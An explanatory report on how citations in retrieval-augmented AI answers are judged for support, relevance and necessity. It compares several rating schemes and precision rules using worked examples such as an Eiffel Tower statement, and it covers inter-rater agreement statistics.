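# How citations in retrieval-augmented AI answers are rated for support, relevance and necessity

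## What is being rated when a citation is rated?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches the web or another collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which uses that material to answer a question. Many such systems attach citations to their answers, typically as small numbered links at the ends of sentences. Rating a citation means judging how well it serves the sentence it is attached to, above all whether the source supports that sentence.

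Researchers have not settled on one way to rate citations, and their terminology varies just as much. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted 300 evaluation metrics, some of which measure other qualities, such as fluency. They found only two evaluation frameworks in use in more than one paper.

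### From a question to a cited answer

The operator of a system usually cuts the documents into passages in advance. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical collection, built for a shared test of such systems at the Text Retrieval Conference. It contains 113.5 million passages from about 11 million web documents. Each passage is ten sentences long and overlaps the next by five. Before the system writes an answer, a search program picks the few passages that seem to match the question best. Each of these is a retrieved source, whether or not the answer cites it.

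Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, write the process in two lines:

S = Retriever(D, Q)

R, C = Generator(S, Q)

D is the document collection, Q the question, S the set of retrieved sources, R the answer and C its citations. Raters divide the answer into statements, usually one per sentence, though some split a sentence into its separate claims. Each statement has its own set of cited sources, a subset of S that may be empty.

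Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models gives an example of a cited answer. A user asks who won Euro 2024. The model generates the search query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and uses the results to write two sentences, which it returns with two annotations. One annotation links characters 0 to 56, the sentence with the score, to an Al Jazeera page. The other links the sentence about Spain's record fourth title to UEFA's site. A citation is therefore a record that pairs a stretch of text with a web address, and it does not guarantee that the page contains the claim.

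Systems differ in when they make that pairing. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the approaches that draw on outside sources retrieve before writing, while 18% write first and then look for sources that fit. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. *VeriCite* (2025) explains that a model writing from retrieved passages can produce the citation markers itself, as ordinary tokens, the units of text it generates one after another. The markers can then be wrong in the same way as any other word.

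Systems also differ in how much text a citation points to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in its documentation how documents are split into sentences so that a citation can point to one sentence or several in a row. Google's example points to a whole page. A rater can check a sentence quickly but may have to search a page for the relevant line.

### What readers do with citations

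AI answers with links now reach most people who search the web, at least in the United States. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey of US adults, 77% came across AI summaries at least sometimes and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025.

Few people follow the links in AI answers to check them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. These adults clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be somewhat higher, but it would still be low.

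People give a more flattering account of their own checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*. Looking at the sources the chatbot provided was among the most common ways respondents reported checking an answer, but only 14 said they always checked. One person the researchers interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

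In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot, which answered with no citations, one, or five. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, although random citations earned less trust than real search results did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, even though holding the mouse over a citation number to see the address counted as a check. If readers trust cited answers more without checking the citations, someone else has to check whether the citations deserve that trust.

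### Four questions about one statement

An invented example shows how much there is to find out. An answer contains the statement "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall", and the system has retrieved five sources:

| Source | What it contains | Support for the statement on its own |
|---|---|---|
| P1, a museum page | the date only | partial |
| P2, an engineering database | the height only | partial |
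| P3, an unsigned travel blog | date and height | full |
| P4, a page about the tower | only that it was built for a fair in Paris | none |
| P5, the tower's official site | date, height and builder | full |

Support is how much of a statement's content a source confirms, and raters often grade it as full, partial or none. If two sources, P1 and P2, each confirm a different half of a statement, a rater who looks at one citation at a time will miss that together they support it fully.

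Relevance is a less demanding standard. P1 meets it because it supports the date. P4 is about the same tower and might well interest the same reader, but it supports neither half of the statement, so it would be an irrelevant citation. Someone who remembers that the fair took place in 1889 may feel that P4 confirms the date, but they would be getting the date from memory.

Whether a citation is necessary depends on which other sources the answer cites. If the answer cites only P1 and P2, both are necessary, because removing either one leaves half the statement unsupported. If it also cites P5, which supports the whole statement, all three citations become redundant. P5 covers what P1 and P2 each contribute, and P1 and P2 together cover the whole statement without P5. Removing every redundant citation at once would leave the statement with no source, so a rater has to test the removals one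 by one.

If an answer cites only P3, the blog supports the whole statement, is relevant, and is necessary because nothing else is cited. But the system had also retrieved the official site, which a reader would have more reason to believe. P3 is therefore a substandard citation, meaning one that is relevant but should be replaced by a more helpful retrieved source. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that a science-fiction film script supports a statement on inertia less credibly than a physics book would.

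A rater can judge support and relevance from the statement and one source. To judge need, the rater must also see the statement's other citations. To judge whether a better source was available, the rater must see everything the system retrieved. Xu and colleagues observe that commercial search products such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot show users only the cited sources. A reader of the answer that cites P3 would therefore not know that the system had also retrieved P5.

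### Where the practice came from

Developers added citations to these systems partly to help raters. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. One of the model's commands saved a quotation from the current page, along with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the saved quotations. Without these references, raters would have had to research every claim themselves, which the developers thought too difficult and too subjective.

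Those judges compared two answers at a time, spending about ten minutes on each pair. They rated the trustworthiness of the references and marked each claim for support and relevance to the question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. These ratings covered much of what this report discusses, but the training used only the final verdict on which answer was better.

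*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that included its evidence in the answer as a quotation, which the software forced to match the source exactly. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation.

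To mark an answer "supported", raters had to find the evidence sufficient to convince them that the whole answer was true, and a rater who happened to know that the answer was false had to mark it unsupported. This mixes what the source contains with what the rater knows. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues had already proposed shared guidelines that keep the two apart in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Under their standard, Attributable to Identified Sources, a sentence is attributable if a reader would accept it with "According to" and the source's name in front of it.

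### Programs that rate citations

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers automate much of it. An entailment model decides whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, a task known as natural language inference (NLI). For citations, the source is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. A good entailment model should answer yes for P5 and no for both P1, which lacks the height, and P4. A yes-or-no answer therefore doesn't distinguish the half-useful museum page from the useless one. Joining P1 and P2 into one premise should change the answer to yes, but according to *VeriCite*, such models struggle when one statement needs several sources.

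An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model given written instructions and the material to rate. Thakur and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time. In the prompt, they suggested asking whether it would be accurate to put "according to the citation" in front of the sentence, and they required the model to answer full support, partial support or no support, without explanation.

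The main advantage of an LLM judge is flexibility. An entailment model measures little besides support, but researchers can prompt an LLM judge to rate whether a citation is redundant or whether another source would be better, and include the other sources in the prompt. To check whether its ratings are accurate, researchers compare them with gold labels, the ratings they treat as correct, which usually come from people.

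### Precision, recall and agreement

Nearly every scheme uses precision and recall, two scores that come from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of the returned pages that are useful, and recall is the share of all the useful pages in the collection that the search returned. If a search returns ten pages, six of them useful, from a collection that holds twelve useful pages, its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/12.

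Recall and precision have slightly different meanings when applied to citations. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that count as good under a scheme's rule. If an answer has four statements, three of them supported, and six citations, three of them good, its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 0.5. The two scores aren't interchangeable, because recall is a share of statements and precision is a share of citations.

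Agreement between raters needs more care. Nakano and colleagues reported that two of their judges agreed 73% of the time on which answer was better. A bare percentage like that is hard to read, because people who guess also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label the same 100 citations, and each finds 80 supported and 20 unsupported. They agree on 70 of the supported ones and 10 of the unsupported ones, so pₒ is 0.80. Raters labeling at random in those proportions would both choose "supported" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both choose "unsupported" 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

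If each rater had split the labels evenly, pₑ would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A low kappa can therefore result from careless rating or from a set of citations that are nearly all good.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also give more weight to a disagreement between full and no support than to one between full and partial support. For the same hundred citations, alpha is 0.38, practically the same as kappa.

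When the aim is to rank systems, as it often is, rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a program ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which is based on the differences between each system's two ranks, is 0.8. Both range from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical rankings.

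Thakur and colleagues used tau to compare rankings of whole systems and kappa to compare labels on single citations. A high tau does not show that any individual rating is reliable, because a program that overrates every system's citations to the same degree may rank the systems correctly while mislabeling a large share of the citations.

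## When does a passage support a sentence?

Rashkin and colleagues based their standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), on the "according to" test. The test is hard to apply consistently because a sentence may depend on the one before it, and a source may imply something without stating it.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues define attribution for standalone propositions, which are sentences that make sense on their own once the reader knows when they were written. Such a sentence s, written at time t, is attributable to P, the set of passages the system provides as evidence, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, interpreting s as of time t.

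One example is the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The evidence is a short Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't mention his age, but it supports the sentence because a reader can work out that he turned 25 in February 1968.

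Whether a source supports a sentence can depend on when the sentence is said. George Harrison died in November 2001, so a source with that date supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2021 but would not have in 2010. The generic hearer is an idealization, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real raters' cultural background and expertise can affect their verdicts. The definition also leaves the level of confidence to whoever applies it.

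Many sentences in an answer depend on earlier text for their meaning. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old", which on its own could describe anyone. Raters therefore judge the reply's explicature, a paraphrase with the same meaning that needs no surrounding text. Here the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out. "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be enough, because it doesn't specify when. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles", raters couldn't tell which band "the band" referred to, so they would have no explicature to judge.

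The rating has two stages. Raters first see the sentence and the conversation, without the source, and say whether they understand all of the information in the sentence. The interface shows them the source only if they do, and then asks whether it fully supports that information. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters can otherwise use it to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out.

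Under the guidelines, raters in the second stage must answer no if any part of the sentence is missing from the source, if the wording is misleading, or if even a slight detail has changed. They should imagine having written the source and consider whether they would accept the sentence as an accurate account of it. They must ignore whether the source is trustworthy, so the unsigned blog P3 supports the Eiffel Tower statement as well as the official site P5 does.

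### Full, partial and no support

A yes-or-no verdict treats P1, the half-useful museum page, no better than P4. Rashkin and colleagues accepted that some uses would need a finer measure, and a common one has three levels. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give the wording for assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC):

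- Full support: all of the information in the sentence is "factually consistent with and supported by the cited segment".
- Partial support: this is true of some of the information, "but other parts of the sentence are not supported".
- No support: the segment is "completely irrelevant and does not support any part of the answer sentence".

A segment is a passage from the collection. A sentence with no citation automatically counts as having no support.

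The third description doesn't quite fit P4, which is about the right tower but confirms nothing in the statement. A rater would still have to choose "no support", because neither of the other levels applies. Thakur and colleagues avoid this problem in their GPT-4o prompt by leaving out irrelevance and asking only whether the citation supports any part of the statement.

Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate the scale with three sentences about sport and society, each compared with the same document on college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport. One sentence, about the effects of COVID-19, gets no support. Another says that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates, though racial inequality remains a concern. It gets partial support because the document mentions Robinson's entry into baseball. The third says that the societal impact of sports has many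 sides, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. It gets full support and is also the vaguest of the three. Vague sentences are easier to support, and the scale doesn't account for this.

Partial support applies both to a long sentence with one unconfirmed detail and to a long sentence with only one confirmed detail. It can also hide an error. The AIS guidelines include an answer that lists six basketball players as four-time winners of the All-Star Game's most valuable player award. According to the source, two of them won it four times and the other four won it three times. An AIS rater has to reject the answer, but on the TREC scale the obvious grade is partial support, the same as for P1, which merely leaves out the tower's height.

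The TREC procedure also lacks the first stage of AIS. In the 2024 round, Thakur and colleagues gave each judge, human or model, the sentence and the cited passage together. One sentence about Taylor Swift began "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John'", without saying which relationship. The passage links the song to her break-up with John Mayer, and both the human judge and GPT-4o chose full support. The answer had just been discussing Mayer, but judges who take the meaning of "this relationship" from the passage would reach the same verdict if the answer had been discussing someone else.

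### Contradiction and silence

A source may fail to support a statement because it doesn't address the matter or because it contradicts the statement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) based AttrScore, a framework for rating citations automatically, on this distinction. An answer is attributable if the source fully supports it, extrapolatory if the source "lacks sufficient information to validate the generated answer", and contradictory if it conflicts with the source.

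In one of their examples, the citation is contradictory because the answer gives Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31% and the cited page gives 3.81%. Another citation is extrapolatory because the answer says that the highest average price of gasoline in the United States was $6.34 a gallon, in California, but the cited article has no figure for California. The article gives a national average of $4.865 and says that the price was above $5 in ten states.

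Yue and colleagues labeled the type of error instead of the degree of support because they thought it would be more useful to readers and to developers trying to correct a model. The drawback is that AttrScore has no middle level, so P1 and P4 both count as extrapolatory even though one of them confirms half of the statement.

Whether a source contradicts an answer can depend on the question, which AttrScore also takes into account. In a constructed example, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, the answer is Phillip, and the cited page says it was Paul. The label is "contradictory". The answer and the page conflict because the question assumes a single apostle. Without that assumption, the page wouldn't rule out that Phillip had a thorn too.

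TREC's biomedical track, BioGen, makes a further distinction. Its systems answer health questions and cite abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, define four labels:

- Supports: at least one sentence in the document agrees with the statement, and no other sentence contradicts it.
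- Contradicts: at least one sentence disagrees with the statement or says the opposite.
- Neutral: the document is on the right topic but contains nothing that would confirm or refute the statement.
- Not relevant: the document has no bearing on the sentence.

In BioGen, a neutral abstract counts as a relevant document because relevance means being about the topic. It is still an irrelevant citation by the stricter standard that P4 fails.

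The second half of the definition of "supports" can change a verdict. Both TREC judges accepted the passage about "Dear John" in full, but it also reports that Swift refuses to admit the song is about Mayer. A BioGen rater would have to decide whether this contradicts the statement.

The four labels did not clearly cover a source that confirms half of a statement. The following year's expert raters had a fifth label, "partially supporting", as Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. They used the five labels to rate 244 abstracts that systems had proposed as evidence for existing answer sentences. The organizers then scored the systems' supporting evidence twice, once counting only full support as correct and once counting partial support as well.

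Suppose that the system in the Eiffel Tower example had also retrieved P6, an old guidebook that gives the right opening date but a height of 324 metres. Applied to the whole statement, the definitions lead to these verdicts:

| Source | AIS | TREC RAG | AttrScore | BioGen, 2025 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5, date and height | attributable | full support | attributable | supporting |
| P1, date only | not attributable | partial support | extrapolatory | partially supporting |
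| P4, neither | not attributable | no support | extrapolatory | neutral |
| P6, same date, different height | not attributable | partial support | contradictory | contradicting |

Each scheme groups the four sources differently, so a count of "failed" citations is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme was used.

A two-way label can hide the difference between claims that a source refutes and claims that it doesn't settle. In a study outside citation rating, *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked the claims against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and could not settle the remaining 30.5%. With only the labels "supported" and "not supported", nearly a third of the claims would have been rated "not supported", and a reader could easily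 have mistaken that for the share that were false.

Contradiction was also uncommon in BioGen. Among the 17 systems whose answers the experts fully rated in 2025, between 1.1% and 6.5% of citations contradicted the sentences they were attached to. Even a low rate can matter in medicine, since a patient may act on a wrong sentence.

Researchers still merge the categories when they only want to know whether a citation supports a sentence. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) combines AttrScore's extrapolatory and contradictory labels into "not attributable". *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) instead uses the separate labels supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. There is good reason to collect the finer labels, because they are easy to merge later, whereas splitting coarse labels means repeating the rating.

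It isn't always clear whether a source supports or contradicts a statement. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, a paper on their entry in the 2025 BioGen track, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) note that contradictory medical evidence often takes the form of negation, hedging or conditions that apply only to certain patients. In their example, one study finds that a biomarker is correlated with a disease, while another finds "no association after adjustment for confounders", where confounders are other factors that might explain the link. They treat the second finding as a refutation. It does refute a statement that the link is independent of those factors, but a statement only that the two are correlated could still be true of the unadjusted data.

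### Inference, background knowledge and overstatement

Simple arithmetic doesn't disqualify a source under AIS, as the Harrison example shows, but rating is harder when the rater also has to make assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*. The statement to be rated is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater must know that these three films make up the trilogy. The source mentions the theatrical edition only for the first film, so the rater has to assume that the other two running times are for that edition too. Rashkin and colleagues present this as a hard case and do not settle it.

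Their instructions tell raters to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, but nobody can follow this literally. Even in the Harrison paragraph, a reader has to assume that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. Raters have to judge how much to assume, and people who know the standard well may be stricter. In one answer about the musician John Mayer's charity work, the source identified the creator of a fund only as "mayer". The trained raters accepted it, but two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, did not. The surname alone left them in some doubt about who it was, even though the same passage goes on to say that the fund auctions "exclusive john mayer items".

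Specialist knowledge raises the same problem on a larger scale. Under AIS, raters set aside sources they would need expertise to understand, such as a table of biochemical reactions. Under TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, raters instead think of themselves as healthcare professionals when they decide whether a sentence is clear. This keeps difficult material in the evaluation, but a patient who follows the citation may not be able to see that it supports the answer.

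Judges can also use their own knowledge without noticing. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges occasionally rated a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage backed it. They suspected that the judges were relying on their memory or understanding of the topic.

Raters need to read closely to catch overstatement, because most of the sentence is usually right. In one example from the AIS guidelines, an answer says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The answer is true, since the subway opened that October, but the rater must still mark it as not fully attributable because this source doesn't establish that it was late in the year. In another example, a caption says a politician won 11 "seats" in San José. The caption fails because the source table lists 11 under San José without saying what the number counts.

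Thakur and colleagues were more lenient in a similar case. An answer said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the text they quote from the cited passage concerns only one partner. GPT-4o chose partial support, the human judge chose full support, and Thakur and colleagues agreed with the human. By the reasoning used to reject "late 1904", the plural should have ruled out full support. GPT-4o's prompt included the "according to" test, so using the same test doesn't guarantee applying it equally strictly.

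A three-level scale reduces the consequences, since "late 1904" would be rated as partially supported. But it also gives a slight exaggeration the same grade as a sentence that is half invented.

### One citation at a time, or all together

Suppose an answer cites P1 for the tower's opening date and P2 for its height. AIS defines P as a set, so the test is whether it is accurate to say "According to P1 and P2, the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall". This is accurate, so the statement passes. A rater who sees the sources one at a time would rate each as partial support on the TREC scale.

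AttrScore evaluates one source at a time. If a sentence has two citations at the end, Yue and colleagues treat each as a separate sample, so P1 and P2 would both be extrapolatory and a fully supported statement would have two failed citations. They regard a single source and statement as the basic unit of more complicated cases. But the separate labels don't always show whether the sources together support the statement. If the answer had cited P1 and a second page that also gave only the date, the labels would have been the same, but neither source would have supported the height. To tell the two cases apart, a rater has to record which part of the statement each source confirms.

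The TREC RAG track rates only the first citation of each sentence. Systems in the 2024 round could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, and there wasn't enough money to have people read them all. The order of the citations can therefore change the rating. A sentence that cites P5 and then P1 gets full support, but the same sentence gets only partial support if it cites P1 first, even though the reader has the same two passages. Thakur and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once, but their informal impression was that it judged better with one.

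The gap between the two methods can be wider than it is for P1 and P2. If the three running times were on three separate pages, none would contain the total of 558 minutes or enough information to calculate it. A rater judging each page separately could reasonably give each one no support, while a rater reading all three together could add up the times and give full support.

Sources are harder to rate together when they disagree. P5 gives the tower's height as 330 metres and P6 gives it as 324. Rated separately, P5 supports the statement that the tower is 330 metres tall and P6 contradicts it. If the two are rated together, the sentence "According to P5 and P6, the tower stands 330 metres tall" would be misleading. BioGen's definition of "supports" covers conflicting sentences within one document but not conflicts between documents, since each document gets its own label.

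### Sentences and claims

A rater can also divide the statement itself. The Eiffel Tower sentence makes two claims, one about the date and one about the height:

| What the rater judges | P1 alone | P2 alone | P1 and P2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | partial | partial | full |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" | full | none | full |
| "The Eiffel Tower stands 330 metres tall" | none | full | full |

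Once the claims are separated, neither passage gets a partial grade, because P1 and P2 each fully support a different half of the sentence. A rater who sees only one source at a time can now establish that every claim has a source. Splitting works here because the sentence is two independent facts joined by "and". It would not help with the trilogy's running time, which is a single claim that needs all three pages.

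BioGen's guidelines ask raters to identify each "atomic" assertion, a statement of a single fact, and label it against every cited document. In practice, the 2024 track used whole sentences to approximate assertions, as Gupta and colleagues note in their overview of that year. The guidelines also exclude some text from rating, such as questions to the user, the system's remarks about itself, and definitions of medical terms, so a bad citation for a definition would go unnoticed.

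Splitting a sentence into assertions can change its meaning. One sample sentence in the guidelines says that several treatments are available when a kidney stone has been present for almost three years, but the sample assertion says only that several treatments are available for a kidney stone. An abstract about ordinary kidney stones would support the assertion, but it might not mention stones that have been present for years.

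Leaving out a condition can also create a contradiction. In another sample answer in the guidelines, pain after a hip replacement decreases consistently "in the first week". The sample assertion omits the week. The guidelines then illustrate the label "contradicts" with a document sentence about pain that increases *after* the first week. That sentence conflicts with the shortened assertion but is compatible with the original answer. The remedy is to carry every condition over into each claim, much as an explicature carries over the context of a sentence.

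Raters catch errors in larger units of text that they would miss in smaller ones. When Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to news summaries, they had raters judge each summary as a whole, because two accurate pieces of text can give a false impression together. Suppose an article says that a minister resigned and that an inquiry began a month later. A summary that mentions the inquiry first and says that the minister "then" resigned reports both events but reverses their order. But judging the whole summary makes the standard strict. Under the guidelines, a summary of a rugby match fails partly because it names the stadium, which the article does not.

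## When is a cited source irrelevant, redundant or substandard?

Suppose an answer cites P1, P2 and P4 for the Eiffel Tower statement. P1 and P2 together fully support it, so a rater who judges only the whole set won't notice that P4 adds nothing. The rater has to judge each citation separately to find such a source, which is the purpose of citation precision.

Most schemes count P4 as a bad citation. They disagree about sources that repeat what the other citations establish, and about sources that support the statement when a better source was available.

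### Two rules for citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate answers from four commercial search products, among them Bing Chat and Perplexity. A system could reach high citation recall by attaching every page on the web to every sentence, so they needed a second score that would fall if it did. Their raters grade each citation as full, partial or no support. If a statement has several citations, the raters also judge whether the cited pages together support it fully. The formula is:

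precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statements. T_ps is the number that partially support their statements, counted only when a statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a citation after each benefit. Each page supports only the benefit it is cited for, but both citations count because they did not want to penalize a system for combining sources. If the system also cited a third page that supported both benefits, the first two citations would no longer count, even though each would still follow the words it supports.

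In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) wanted a rule that a program could apply. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), uses an entailment model that outputs only yes or no, so it cannot grade a citation as partial support. Instead, it tests whether the other citations still support the statement without that one.

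Let φ(x, s) be 1 if the model finds that text x entails statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the set of sources cited for s. ALCE labels a citation c "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

(a) φ(c, s) = 0

(b) φ(C without c, s) = 1

This label applies when the source cannot support the statement alone and the remaining sources support it without that source. A citation scores 1 if the label does not apply and the whole set C supports the statement. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

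The rule needs the requirement that C support the statement. Without it, an answer that cites only P4 would score 1. Removing P4 leaves no sources, and an empty set doesn't support the statement, so condition (b) would fail and P4 would not get the label. The requirement prevents this, but it also gives 0 to an answer that cites only P1, which does confirm the date. A developer could raise that answer's precision by deleting the citation, which would leave the reader with less evidence.

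Gao and colleagues chose not to require the smallest possible set of sources. They point out that people often cite extra sources to make a claim more credible, and that readers may welcome several sources for something as serious as medical advice.

### Six ways to cite the same statement

The table shows the scores of six sets of citations for the Eiffel Tower statement. Under strict necessity, which is a harsher rule than ALCE's, a citation counts only if removing it would leave the statement unsupported. LongCite's rule counts any citation that supports at least part of the statement.

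| Sources cited | ALCE | Strict necessity | LongCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| P3 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| P3, P5 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| P1, P2, P4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| P1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| P1, P3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

The strict-necessity column keeps ALCE's requirement that the whole set of citations support the statement. Without that requirement, citing P1 alone would score 1/1, because removing P1 leaves the statement unsupported.

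If these were six sentences in one answer, its eleven citations would have a precision of 73% (8/11) under ALCE, 55% under strict necessity and 91% under LongCite. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to calculate it.

The formula of Liu and colleagues gives the same six scores as ALCE, but the two rules are not equivalent. They differ, for example, if the answer cites P1, P2 and a new source P7, an almanac that gives only the opening date. No source supports the whole statement but the three together do, so all three partially supporting citations count under the formula, for a score of 3/3. ALCE gives 1/3 because only P2 counts. P1 and P7 are each "irrelevant" because the other still supplies the date, although removing both would leave the date without a source.

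Gao and colleagues acknowledge this fault and say that such a citation should not lose credit. They could not easily fix it at the time because no existing model could recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. The human raters who checked ALCE's scores used a more lenient rule. They counted a citation if the whole set supported the statement and the citation supported at least part of it. For the set P1 and P3, they would give 2/2 where the program gives 1/2. Even if the entailment model made no mistakes, the human and automatic precision scores would therefore still disagree somewhat, because the rules differ.

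The label "irrelevant" is also misleading because ALCE's score does not distinguish irrelevant citations, such as P4, from redundant ones. When an answer cites P1 and P3, the museum page supports half the statement and is redundant only because the blog covers the same half.

### Necessary, or merely not useless?

Later papers have sometimes described ALCE's rule as a test of necessity. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates medical texts, such as a note that a model writes from a doctor-patient conversation, with each sentence citing numbered turns of that conversation. It calls a citation necessary if the citation supports the sentence by itself or if removing it leaves the sentence unsupported. This definition is the exact logical opposite of ALCE's two conditions, so the scores are the same. But it makes P3 and P5 both "necessary" when an answer cites them together, although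 either could be removed.

Xie and colleagues also say the test is meant to find redundant citations. In their example, a sentence cites turns 21, 22 and 23, but only the first two are relevant to it. The test catches turn 23, which is irrelevant in the same way as P4, but it would miss the redundancy if two turns each stated the whole fact.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and change the rule in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*. Generative engine optimization is the practice of editing web pages so that AI search systems will cite them more often. The team built AgentGEO, which identifies why a system did not cite a page and then edits the page, and they wanted to know whether the resulting citations were sound. Crediting Gao and colleagues, they define precision as the share of "citations whose removal would leave the corresponding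 statement unsupported". This definition counts only strictly necessary citations, so P3 and P5 together score 0/2.

They report a citation precision of 69.3% with the edited pages and 61.1% with the originals, and describe these scores as consistent with ALCE's. The comparison is reliable only if their program applied ALCE's rule. It may have, since they also say the judging followed ALCE's protocol. If both rules credit a citation only when the full set of citations supports the statement, every citation that passes strict necessity also passes ALCE's rule, so an answer's precision can be lower under strict necessity than under ALCE's rule, but not higher.

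Strict necessity is a poor rule even for someone who dislikes redundancy. An answer that cites only the unsigned blog scores 1/1. Adding the official site improves the evidence but lowers the score to 0/2, as if both sources were useless. Only one of them is redundant, so a rule that penalized redundancy in proportion would give 1/2.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, drop the removal test. They had models answer questions about long documents and cite particular sentences or short runs of sentences. GPT-4o then judged whether each cited snippet supported at least some key points of the statement it was cited for. They say ALCE may overlook partial support because its entailment model is too limited.

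That explains only part of the difference. Even a perfect entailment model would reject P1 when the answer also cites P3, because P3 supports the whole statement and P1 supports only part of it. Liu and colleagues' formula also gives P1 no credit, although their raters could recognize partial support. The disagreement is about whether a source that supports only part of a statement deserves credit when another cited source supports all of it.

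Judging each source alone has its own weakness when a statement combines facts from several sources. For example, an answer might give the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy and cite three pages, each with the length of one film. A strict judge could score these citations 0/3 under LongCite's rule, and the formula of Liu and colleagues would give the same score. ALCE would give 3/3, provided that its entailment model can add the times, because the total can't be calculated without all three pages.

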